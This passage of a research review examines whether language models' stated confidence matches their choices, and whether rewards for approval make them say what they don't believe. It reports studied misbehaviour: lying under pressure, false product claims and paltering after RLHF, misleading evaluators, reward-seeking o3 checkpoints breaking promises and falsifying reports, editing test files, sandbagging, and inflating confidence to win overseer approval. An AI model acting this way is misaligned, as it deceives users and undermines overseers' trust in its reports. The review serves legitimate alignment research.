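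- Uniformity: the same method of reading the state should work for different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the state should help to determine what the model writes.

A state can seem to meet one condition for belief without being a belief. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier to predict from a network's internal activity whether a statement was true, and its accuracy on common facts was above 80%. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

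Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that bets can reveal a model's beliefs the way they reveal a person's, since nobody can pay a model and it might not care about money. They recommend looking inside the network instead. Most later research has used choices anyway, describing the payoffs in the prompt.

### Comparing a report with a choice

The researcher describes a case and asks the model for a probability. The researcher then describes the same case in a separate conversation, so that the first answer can't influence the second, and offers a choice with stated payoffs. The payoffs determine a cutoff probability, and the model's choice should match whether its stated probability is above or below that cutoff.

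Smolin and Wilder give the example of a model that puts an event at 60% but rejects a bet on it at 2 to 1. If a bet gains *r* points when the event happens and loses 1 point when it doesn't, its expected value at a credence of *p* is *rp* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 1/(*r* + 1). For *r* = 2, the cutoff is one third. At 60%, the bet has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points, compared with 0 for declining.

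The refusal has several possible explanations. The model may be acting on a credence below one third, in which case its report of 60% is false. It may dislike losses enough to decline at 60%, which is the right choice for anyone who treats a lost point as more than three times as bad as a gained point is good. It may also have got the arithmetic wrong, or given an answer that it wouldn't repeat on a second try. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) makes the general point that different preferences can justify the same choice under different probabilities, so nobody can work out a model's preferences from its choices without knowing its credence. The paper therefore also asks the model for a probability and uses the answer as a stand-in for the credence.

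Varying the payoffs helps narrow down the credence that would explain a model's choices. A model that accepts the bet at 4 to 1, where the cutoff is 20%, but declines it at 2 to 1 is choosing like a risk-neutral bettor with a credence between 20% and 33%. Researchers can also estimate the cutoff instead of imposing one. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) fits a cutoff to a model's decisions to accept or decline contracts, then counts how many of those decisions match what the cutoff and the model's reported chances of success would predict.

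Asking models to name their own odds works less well. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4o gave even odds on 81% of its answers when a short prompt asked for fair odds, apparently because it misunderstood the question.

### Severe penalties for wrong answers

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost λ points and declining scored 0. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only if its confidence is above λ/(1 + λ). This is the same scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues use for exams, written in different notation. The penalty went up to 100 points, at which a model should answer only if it is more than 99% confident.

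The models answered nearly every question at every penalty. Their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, so a change in reported confidence doesn't explain why they kept answering. The table shows results for five of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are adjusted for the size of the penalty.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the stated confidence | Score from the model's own decisions | Score if its stated confidence decides |
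|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.76 | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 0.94 | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

GPT-5-nano usually answered when its confidence was 51% and the penalty for a wrong answer was 10 points, even though answering had an expected score of about −4.4 points. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference to any of them.

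For the last column, Wang and colleagues applied the correct cutoff to each model's stated confidence after the fact. Scores improved, and they conclude that models have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to use it. Models clearly fail to use it, but whether it is useful is less certain. Every score in the last column is below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher, and any rule that mostly declines will look good at these penalties. The stated confidence was also badly calibrated on this question set, with an ECE between 0.47 and 0.85 across the ten models.

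A model's decisions can match its reported confidence even when its judgment is poor. Qwen3-Next has the best agreement in the table and the worst scores, probably because it reported such high confidence that answering was often the consistent choice. A model that always claimed certainty and always answered would have perfect agreement, even if its answers were wrong.

### A test without known preferences

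A model that keeps answering under heavy penalties may be ignoring its credence, or it may be ignoring the payoffs in the prompt and acting on its own preferences. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Khurram Yamin and colleagues avoid this ambiguity with a test that has two conditions and assumes nothing about the model's preferences.

First, the reported probability should contain everything the model knows that bears on its choice. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses 50 of them as ill and 50 as healthy. If 20 of the first group turn out to be ill and only 10 of the second, the diagnoses contained information that the reports left out. No set of preferences can explain this, because someone whose credence really was 30% for every patient would have no way to tell which patients were more likely to be ill.

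The second condition is that as the reported probability rises, choices should shift towards actions that are relatively better if the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues prove that both conditions hold exactly when some near-rational agent could have the reported probabilities as its real credences and make the same choices. Their definition of near-rational is broad enough to include agents that choose partly at random.

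Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four kinds of diagnosis: heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. For each case, the model could make the diagnosis, rule it out or defer. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition. To measure the size of the failure, they predicted the true diagnosis from the reported probability alone, then from the probability and the model's action together. Adding the action reduced the error by 15% on average for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the other three.

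This is why they call the discrepancies small for the strongest models, though the averages hide considerable variation. On heart disease, adding DeepSeek's action reduced the error by 22%. The models did better on the second condition. Their choices clearly moved in the right direction in nine of the 16 combinations, and only Llama on fever clearly violated it.

Meeting both conditions wouldn't prove that a model holds the credences it reports. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated model could deliberately misreport and still pass. The test also can't detect the behavior that Wang and colleagues found. An action that never varies carries no information, so a model that answers every question automatically meets the first condition. It also meets a weak form of the second, because its choices look like those of an agent that wants to answer regardless of the consequences.

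### One hidden number

Smolin and Wilder ask whether a single number per case can explain all of a model's reports and decisions about that case. They gave each of nine models 16 prompts per case, with 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in transcripts of the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. In three of the prompts, they asked how likely the event was, as a number, a range or a verbal rating. In the other 13, they asked for a decision, and 12 of those included stated cutoffs, bets or penalties for error.

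The statistical model gives each case a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1. For each decision prompt, the probability of saying yes depends on *z* alone and can only rise with it:

logit Pr(yes) = *a* + *b* logit(*z*), with *b* > 0,

where logit(*x*) is ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). The model's effective cutoff is the *z* at which this probability is one half. After estimating the curves on some cases, Smolin and Wilder took new cases, inferred *z* from the three reports and predicted the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse.

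For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. They stayed good when the researchers estimated the curves on two domains and applied them to the third. Weaker models were much less predictable, and allowing a second hidden number didn't help. In the best models, one plainly stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

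A model can rank cases well and still use the wrong cutoff. A risk-neutral agent would make the same choices given a threshold of one third, a bet at 2 to 1, or a rule that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models treated these differently, and often needed a higher credence to act when the prompt described a bet. A model that reports 60% and declines to act fits this pattern, though Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that risk aversion could make that rational. The differences largely disappeared in the strongest models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra.

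In a further experiment, two models wrote out several lines of reasoning about the same case and gave several probabilities after each one. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the lines of reasoning. In any test that elicits the report and the choice in separate conversations, some apparent conflicts between them may therefore arise because the model reasoned differently each time and reached different credences.

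### Does confidence cause the choice?

Stated confidence could predict choices without influencing them, for instance if hard questions lower confidence and also make models decline. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) looked for a causal link in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They first gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions on obscure facts, with no option to decline, and measured the probability of the chosen answer. Then they repeated the questions and allowed the models to decline. GPT-4o declined 57% of the time, and its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it declined, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or decline.

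For the causal test, researchers added a fixed pattern to the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, while it processed each question. The model declined to answer 28.2% of the time without any push, 66.5% when pushed towards low confidence, and 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence.

The effect is large, but the pattern reflected both confidence in the answer and the tendency to decline. Kumaran and colleagues built it by comparing questions where the best answer was far more probable than the option to decline with questions where the gap was small. Adding the pattern could therefore shift the choice partly by changing the tendency to decline directly. The earlier measurements, taken before the model had the option to decline, avoid this problem but are only correlations.

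Kumaran and colleagues also told models to decline if their confidence was below a given threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, but was far too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to decline as to answer at a threshold of about 46%. With the same prompt, Gemma declined less than 5% of the time at thresholds below 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best, and Gemma's decisions then also depended on its confidence. They left out Llama 3.1 70B because it declined only 4% of the time when it had a free choice. The models in Wang and colleagues' study behaved the same way, so Kumaran and colleagues' results describe only models that decline often enough to study.

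A model's stated confidence can also predict its choices better than it predicts whether its answers are right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and stated their confidence. Later they saw their answers again and chose whether to give them to a user or say "I don't know". Across all conditions, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

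The gap alone is weak evidence, because if a model commits to an answer exactly when its confidence is at least 70%, confidence will predict commitment perfectly even if it predicts accuracy poorly. So Kumaran took the four models that didn't write out their reasoning first and removed the part of their stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. What was left still predicted whether the model would decline (median AUROC 0.64), but not whether the answer was right (0.49).

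Kumaran concludes that stated confidence partly expresses a readiness to stand by an answer, separate from the evidence for it. An error shared by the report and the later choice would produce the same result, so it is still unclear what this extra component is. Either way, these reports have the opposite fault to the medical model's report, which went unused. They correspond with what the model does, so they do fairly well on Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use but worse on accuracy.

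### Errors of belief and errors of decision

A model can make a bad choice because its credence is wrong or because it applies that credence badly. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two errors by using problems with a known true probability. The belief loss is the expected loss from acting on the reported probability, compared with taking the best action. The optimization residual is the further loss from what the model actually did.

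Suppose the true chance of hail is 30%, and the penalty is 2 for a needless warning and 8 for a missed hailstorm. Warning is the better choice whenever the chance of hail is above 20%, so it is the right choice here. The expected penalty is 1.4 for warning and 2.4 for staying silent.

| Reported chance of hail | Action | Belief loss | Optimization residual | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Stay silent | 0 | 1 | 1 |
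| 10% | Stay silent | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | Warn | 1 | −1 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the model's action is better than its report, which can happen if the model acts on a different credence from the one it states.

Sun and colleagues gave models tables of past observations from which they could work out the probability of a new outcome. On the simplest tables, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning made no errors of either kind at any of nine cutoffs. Neither did Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning. As the tables grew more complex, these models began to lose points, mainly because they got the probabilities wrong. GPT-5.5 without reasoning had large optimization residuals even on the simplest tables. Part of its trouble was in applying the penalties for wrong actions, because it still chose the wrong action more than 10% of the time when told the probability. With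 medium reasoning, it reliably chose the right action when given the same information.

### Why the results differ

Capability explains part of the disagreement between the studies. In three of them, stronger models, or models with more time to reason, acted more consistently with the confidence they reported. But Gemini 3 Flash, which made no errors on Sun and colleagues' simple tables, acted consistently with its stated confidence in only 40% of its decisions on Wang and colleagues' hardest questions when penalties were high.

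Sun and colleagues, like Smolin and Wilder, asked the model about outside events, and either choice was an ordinary answer, whereas Wang and colleagues' test required the model to withhold an answer to a question it had just read. Wang and colleagues suspect that models have a built-in tendency to always answer, which would fit the correctness-only reward, since that reward never favors declining. According to Sun and colleagues, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* also found that models tend to fall back on their own preferences instead of adopting those a user specifies.

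How researchers ask also matters, as Gemma's response to a paraphrase shows. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) compared the numbers in models' private reasoning with the confidence they then expressed. The two conflicted in 20.4% of cases when the models' bets were public and in 9.4% in debates between different models.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found that models with well-calibrated confidence reports did not necessarily act in line with them. Models are even less reliable when they explain their choices. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs that differed in efficacy and safety. A simple statistical model of each model's past choices predicted new ones 80% of the time, but the attribute a model named as most important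 matched the one that best explained its choice only 61% of the time.

### What changes when the reward changes

Nearly all of these studies compare finished models, so they can't show whether a gap between report and action comes from pretraining, from a reward for approval or correctness, or from the prompt. The exception is the second half of Sun and colleagues' paper, where they train copies of Qwen3-8B with different rewards on synthetic tables, hail forecasts and clinical notes.

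One reward was 1 minus the squared distance between the reported and the true probability, which the researchers knew because they had generated the data or used an expert's model. Training on it made reports more accurate in all three domains, but decisions improved much less when the model made them in a separate conversation. Training on a second reward, which depended only on the quality of the decision, improved decisions but left the reported probabilities nearly as inaccurate as before. When models trained this way had to state a probability before choosing, much of the gain in their decisions disappeared.

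This fits the incentives, since a reward for choosing well at a stated cutoff never grades a reported number. Sun and colleagues suggest that the decision-trained models learned to go directly from the evidence to an action without forming a probability they could report. The results don't rule out that the models formed better credences but didn't use them in their reports.

Rewarding reports on half of the training examples and decisions on the other half improved both, whether they were made in the same conversation or in separate ones. A fourth method rewarded the model for reporting accurately and then making a choice that fit the report. It was among the best methods when the model could see its report while choosing, but lost much of its advantage when the report and the choice were in separate conversations. A model trained this way had learned to act on the reported number it could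 see, which doesn't require the report and the choice to come from the same underlying credence.

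## Does rewarding approval, sales or votes make models say what they do not believe?

A model that says it is 90% sure and is right 60% of the time may have a credence of 0.9, in which case it is miscalibrated but honest. If it tells a shopper that a television has an 8K screen when its credence in that is 0.1, its report differs from its belief. A reward for approval could cause either problem, and reward models' tendency to score high stated confidence more favorably could cause both at once. To tell which problem a model has when it makes more false statements after training, researchers have to measure its beliefs separately from its statements.

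### Lies under pressure

The MASK benchmark of Ren and colleagues compares a model's neutral answers with its answers under pressure. Each of its roughly 1,500 examples is built around a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A second language model records which position, if any, each reply takes. The benchmark doesn't count a reply as a lie if it is evasive or if the model has no consistent belief.

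The researchers tested the leading models of early 2025. Among the ten whose figures they list, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. None was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases, because models that didn't lie often evaded the question. The researchers' hand labels for 150 examples matched the automated verdicts 86.4% of the time. They later asked GPT-4o, with the pressure removed, whether its earlier statement had been true. Its answers agreed with the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6% of cases, which is hard to explain if the supposed lies were ordinary mistakes.

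It is less clear why the models lied. The usual definition of a lie requires an intent to make someone believe the statement, and Ren and colleagues built that intent into the scenarios instead of testing for it. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), one of the six scenario types gives the model private facts and a system prompt that encourages it to tell the user a false story. Another asks the model for disinformation. A model that writes disinformation on request contradicts its own belief, but it may be writing on someone else's behalf, as a ghostwriter does. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score of Llama 2 7B by 12.2% and that of Llama 2 13B by 8.8%, so instructions explain some of the lying.

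MASK also tests finished models, so it can't show whether a reward for approval taught them to lie. To test that, researchers have to vary the reward or compare a model before and after training.

### Training for customer satisfaction

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) made the before-and-after comparison and measured beliefs as well as statements. The paper takes the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for what people say without caring whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, keeps track of the truth in order to avoid it.

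In their main experiment, a model advises a customer who wants a product with a particular feature. Only the model can see the data on each product's features. The researchers edited the cheapest product's entry to list the feature as present, absent or unspecified, which gave 3,600 scenarios. The table shows what Llama 3 8B told customers about the feature before and after RLHF for customer satisfaction.

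| What the product table says | Says it is present: before | After | Says it is unknown: before | After | Says it is absent: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 8.8% | 1.0% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% | 16.8% | 5.8% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 26.3% | 6.3% | 61.9% | 25.8% |

The bottom row is the best evidence of insincerity. The model was given the correct answer, and after training it still told about two thirds of customers the opposite. To check whether it had become confused, Liang and colleagues asked it a multiple-choice question about the feature and used the probability of its first token as a measure of its belief. They concluded that the model still mostly tracked the truth but had become "uncommitted to reporting it". Training had the largest effect on claims the model considered unlikely.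 The middle row fits Frankfurt's idea better than it fits lying, because the model had no information to contradict.

They summarize the change with a "Bullshit Index", which is

1 − |correlation between the model's belief and its claim|,

where the belief is a probability and the claim is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". It is close to 0 if claims follow beliefs and close to 1 if they are unrelated. RLHF raised it by 0.285. But the index measures whether claims depend on beliefs, which is different from whether they match. Suppose a model has credences of 0.05, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.95 in four claims. If it asserts the last two and denies the others, its index is 0.11. If it also asserts the second, which it thinks is probably false, its index is still only 0.23. The index can therefore be low for a model that overclaims in a consistent way, and the percentages in the table are easier to interpret.

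RLHF also increased paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of misleading language harmed customers, scoring the best purchase 1 and an unsuitable one −1. Paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 before RLHF and 0.89 after. A model that palters asserts only what it believes, so it is honest in the narrow sense that Evans and colleagues use. MASK wouldn't detect paltering either, because Ren and colleagues count only explicit falsehoods.

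The size of these effects partly reflects the setup. Liang and colleagues took their trained models from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, in which a larger language model played the customer and gave the "human" feedback. It rated the conversation before finding out whether the product was suitable. This is close to the case of raters who never check, where the best policy is to say whatever they like to hear. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, the same training increased paltering and three other kinds of misleading language by only about 8% to 10% each.

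### Sales, votes and engagement

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) rewarded success with an audience more directly. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people, chose between them. The first training method taught the model to imitate the message most of the audience preferred. The second also taught it to predict the audience's comments. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

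GPT-4o then compared each message with its source and flagged problems. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged.

| Problem | Qwen: before | Imitation | With comments | Llama: before | Imitation | With comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Populism in elections | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
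| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Encouraging unsafe behavior on social media | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

El and Zou mostly report relative increases, which sound larger than the absolute changes. The rate of disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, which they report as a 188.6% increase. In sales, Qwen's 57% increase with the first method means about 15 flagged pitches instead of 9 among 1,024 products. Still, the problems became more common after training in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which became less common.

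Gains in sales and engagement are less closely linked to misleading claims than El and Zou suggest in their paper's summary. They pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in misrepresentation, but the two figures come from different versions of Llama. The version with the 6.3% gain had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation. When Qwen learned by imitation alone, its sales hardly improved, yet its misrepresentation rate rose by more than half. Llama's posts won more engagement with less disinformation. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, so some of the change may have come from fine-tuning models on their own writing rather than from the audience's preferences.

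The experiment shows that training for an audience can make a model's text less faithful to its source, but it doesn't test whether the model believes what it writes. In one example, a trained model described a protective watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. In another, it reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article gave the toll as at least 78. The model could have known these details were unsupported, or it could have filled them in carelessly. Asking the trained model neutrally what the source contained would help distinguish the two. Populism is even harder to classify, because a divisive statement needn't be false.

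### Convincing people of wrong answers

The same question arises about an earlier experiment with human evaluators. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The reward for answers came from models of human judgments. The reward for programs depended only on passing the two simplest available tests, because people who checked programs in a pilot study wrote only two or three simple tests.

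Evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators approved more of the models' outputs after training, although the models were barely more accurate. The trained models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their incorrect programs had more tangled code and passed more of the evaluators' own tests.

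The evaluators' stated confidence is less informative because of how the researchers paid them. For programs, claiming to be certain earned $9 if the verdict was correct and $1 if it was incorrect, claiming 75% confidence earned $4 or $2, and "unsure" always earned $2. An evaluator who thought a verdict had only a 50% chance of being correct could therefore expect $5 for claiming certainty, $3 for claiming 75% confidence and $2 for admitting they were unsure. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a proper scoring rule and advise against reading the answers as probabilities. The payments still favored the verdict that an evaluator thought more likely, so they don't undermine the table.

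These results show that approval training can make errors more persuasive to real people, but the models may have believed their wrong answers. Wen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the models' internal activity to detect incorrect programs. It did little better than chance, although the same method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. The RLHF model may have had no internal record that its programs were wrong, in which case it wasn't being insincere, or the classifier may have tracked the wrong signal.

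### Siding with the grader

Besides learning to make pleasing statements, a model can learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader wants and doing it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves just like one that pursues the developer's aims.

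The researchers changed what the model believed about the grader. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents in which the grader prefers one thing and the company's leadership prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Any difference in how the two copies behave must then come from their beliefs about the grader and leadership. The researchers didn't state the preferences in a prompt because a capable model might recognize the prompt as a test.

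They applied this to four saved versions, or checkpoints, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Most of the tests used preferences about trivial matters, such as whether code should have single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more strongly, whether the rival preference came from users, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law. When the documents gave conflicting preferences for two of these other authorities, the results changed comparatively little during training.

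In another test, which bears directly on honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, and then finds that it can't complete its task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards completion and leadership wants honesty | Told that the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
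| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern. The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it read any of the documents, so believing that the grader rewards completion changed little, while believing that the grader rewards honesty made the model much more honest.

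A model could make a promise in good faith and give up later, so a broken promise isn't always insincere. But the model's written reasoning often made the choice explicit. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, the reasoning includes a plan to make the promise and then use the tool, and describes this as deception, so readers don't have to infer the model's belief from its answers to other questions.

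The evidence for a trend comes from a single training run. When the researchers tested their method on models they had trained to please a known authority, it usually identified the right one, but on three of the four coding tests, a model trained to please users appeared to favor the grader slightly. Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks provide separate support. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that passed tests by editing the test files. On one style preference, the average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points for this model and 33 for the original. For a similar pair based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 and 2.

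### Feedback after the outcome is known

Customer ratings, votes and simple tests are imperfect measures of outcomes such as a good purchase or a working program. The harm could come from rewarding outcomes at all, or only from measuring them badly.

Wen and colleagues tested this by repeating their training but rewarding only programs that passed every test and answers about passages that were actually correct. Correctness improved, and the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong outputs rose much less than in the original training. On the passages, the model's arguments became no more convincing, as we would expect when the reward doesn't depend on them.

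The *RLHS* paper shows something similar when the reward is a customer's satisfaction. Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and the shop has none. If the model says so, they buy nothing, which is worth 0. If it claims that one of the televisions is 8K, they buy it, which is worth −1 because it doesn't meet their requirement. But at the end of the conversation they expect the purchase to be worth up to 1, so they rate the lie above the truth. The paper's method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows the customer a simulated outcome of the purchase before they rate the conversation, which leads them to rate the truth higher.

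This works even if the simulated outcome isn't perfectly accurate, as long as the outcome doesn't depend on how the model described the product. The model then can't increase its reward by raising the customer's expectations.

In one study, 200 people shopped with the help of one of two versions of Llama 3 8B. A simulated customer had again provided the feedback in training, but the ratings and purchases below are from real people.

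| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have seen no reason to prefer hindsight training. Both versions learned from a practical reward, with no explicit reward for honesty. They differed in whether the rating came before or after the customer could find out the truth. Hindsight training on shopping alone also improved the model's scores on general tests of hallucination and sycophancy, while training on immediate feedback slightly lowered them.

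Hindsight still rewards good decisions, and false statements can lead to those too. If a customer is needlessly worried about a suitable television, a reassuring falsehood can lead to a purchase worth 1 when the truth would have led to none. People also don't always see what they missed. In the human study, those who bought nothing learned nothing more about the products, so a false claim that put someone off a good purchase would not have changed their rating.

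Better measurement may also fail to remove reward-seeking. If the grader always rewarded exactly what the developer wanted, a reward-seeking model would get full marks, so training would not push it to change. Its honesty would still depend on its belief that a grader was checking. The results from o3 suggest that this can happen in training for task performance, where the model isn't rewarded for pleasing an audience. So bad measurement explains most of what went wrong in the shopping and passage experiments, but it may not fully explain what goes wrong in larger models that can reason about their graders.

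### A separate reward for confessing

Developers can also leave the task reward as it is and add a second one for honesty. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) introduced a proof of concept for this. After its main answer, the model writes a "confession" that lists what the answer was supposed to do and says whether it did. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated can keep that reward and earn another for reporting the cheating.

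The judge is also a language model, so a model could try to fool it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that telling the truth will usually be easier than fooling the judge. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, cheating has a higher expected reward. But once it has cheated, it can easily show how it did so. If the judge accepts a false confession half the time and a true one more often, the true confession has the higher expected reward.

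One experiment deliberately used a weak judge to reward both a model's answers and its confessions about them. The task was to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers. Yet the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100% with the same judge. This is the clearest case of a model's reports staying candid when its task reward is badly measured, though a wrong word count is unusually easy to verify once someone points it out.

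A later training run gave similar results on tests unlike the training tasks. Training made the model more likely to admit that its misbehavior had caused it to fail an objective. Confessions appeared to get worse on one test, where a model might deliberately do badly because high scorers would not be deployed. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why.

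The argument depends on false confessions being riskier than true ones. A model that is good at predicting what the judge will believe could confess to a minor fault and leave out a serious one. To catch this, the judge would have to check the whole answer, which it was already bad at. The method also leaves the incentives for the main answer unchanged, so a user who never sees the confession is no better protected from a false claim.

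Barak and colleagues found that models were more likely to give inaccurate confessions when they had failed because they were confused than when they had misbehaved on purpose. A confession can reveal that a model said something it didn't believe, but it is less useful when the belief itself is wrong.

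## When does paying for accuracy fail to buy an honest report?

A strictly proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the best choice only if the forecaster gains nothing from the report besides the score, the report doesn't affect the event, and the score depends on what really happened. A developer can easily break these conditions, for example by letting a model act alone whenever it claims enough confidence, by publishing its forecasts, or by asking people to grade answers they can't check. Levinstein ruled out some of these cases by assumption, but when they arise in training, a model can do better by misreporting even if the rule is strictly proper and the optimization works perfectly.

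### Approval that depends on the report

For example, an AI agent might want to update a company's database without waiting for a person to review the change. It states the probability that the update will work, and an overseer approves the request if that probability is high enough. The developer also rewards the agent based on the Brier score of its stated probabilities, so the number it gives affects both its reward and whether it gets permission to act.

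Craig Boutilier introduced the general model, in which an expert's payoff is a proper score plus whatever the expert gains from the decision that the report leads to. Boutilier asked what extra payment would make honesty the best policy again. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, consider an overseer who can't make such a payment and controls only the approval rule. Let *p* be the agent's credence, *r* its report, *v* the value of approval in units of Brier score, and *q*(*r*) the probability that the overseer approves. The agent maximizes

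*v* *q*(*r*) − (*r* − *p*)²,

where the second term is the expected cost of misreporting.

Suppose a successful update is worth 3 to the company, a failed one costs it 7, and a declined request is worth 0. The overseer should then approve whenever the agent's credence is above 0.7. If approval is worth 0.04 to the agent and the overseer approves every report of 0.7 or more, an agent with a credence of 0.55 will claim 0.7, because the false claim lowers its expected accuracy reward by only 0.15² = 0.0225. Every agent with a credence between 0.5 and 0.7 will do the same, and the company will lose money on average by approving their requests.

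The overseer can solve this by raising the approval threshold to 0.9. An agent with a credence of exactly 0.7 would lose 0.2² = 0.04 in expected accuracy reward by claiming 0.9, which equals the value of approval. An agent with a lower credence would lose more, so it reports honestly and the overseer declines. An agent with a higher credence loses less, so it claims at least 0.9 and gets approval.

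| Agent's credence | Report with the bar at 0.7 | Approved? | Report with the bar at 0.9 | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 | No | 0.45 | No |
| 0.55 | 0.70 | Yes | 0.55 | No |
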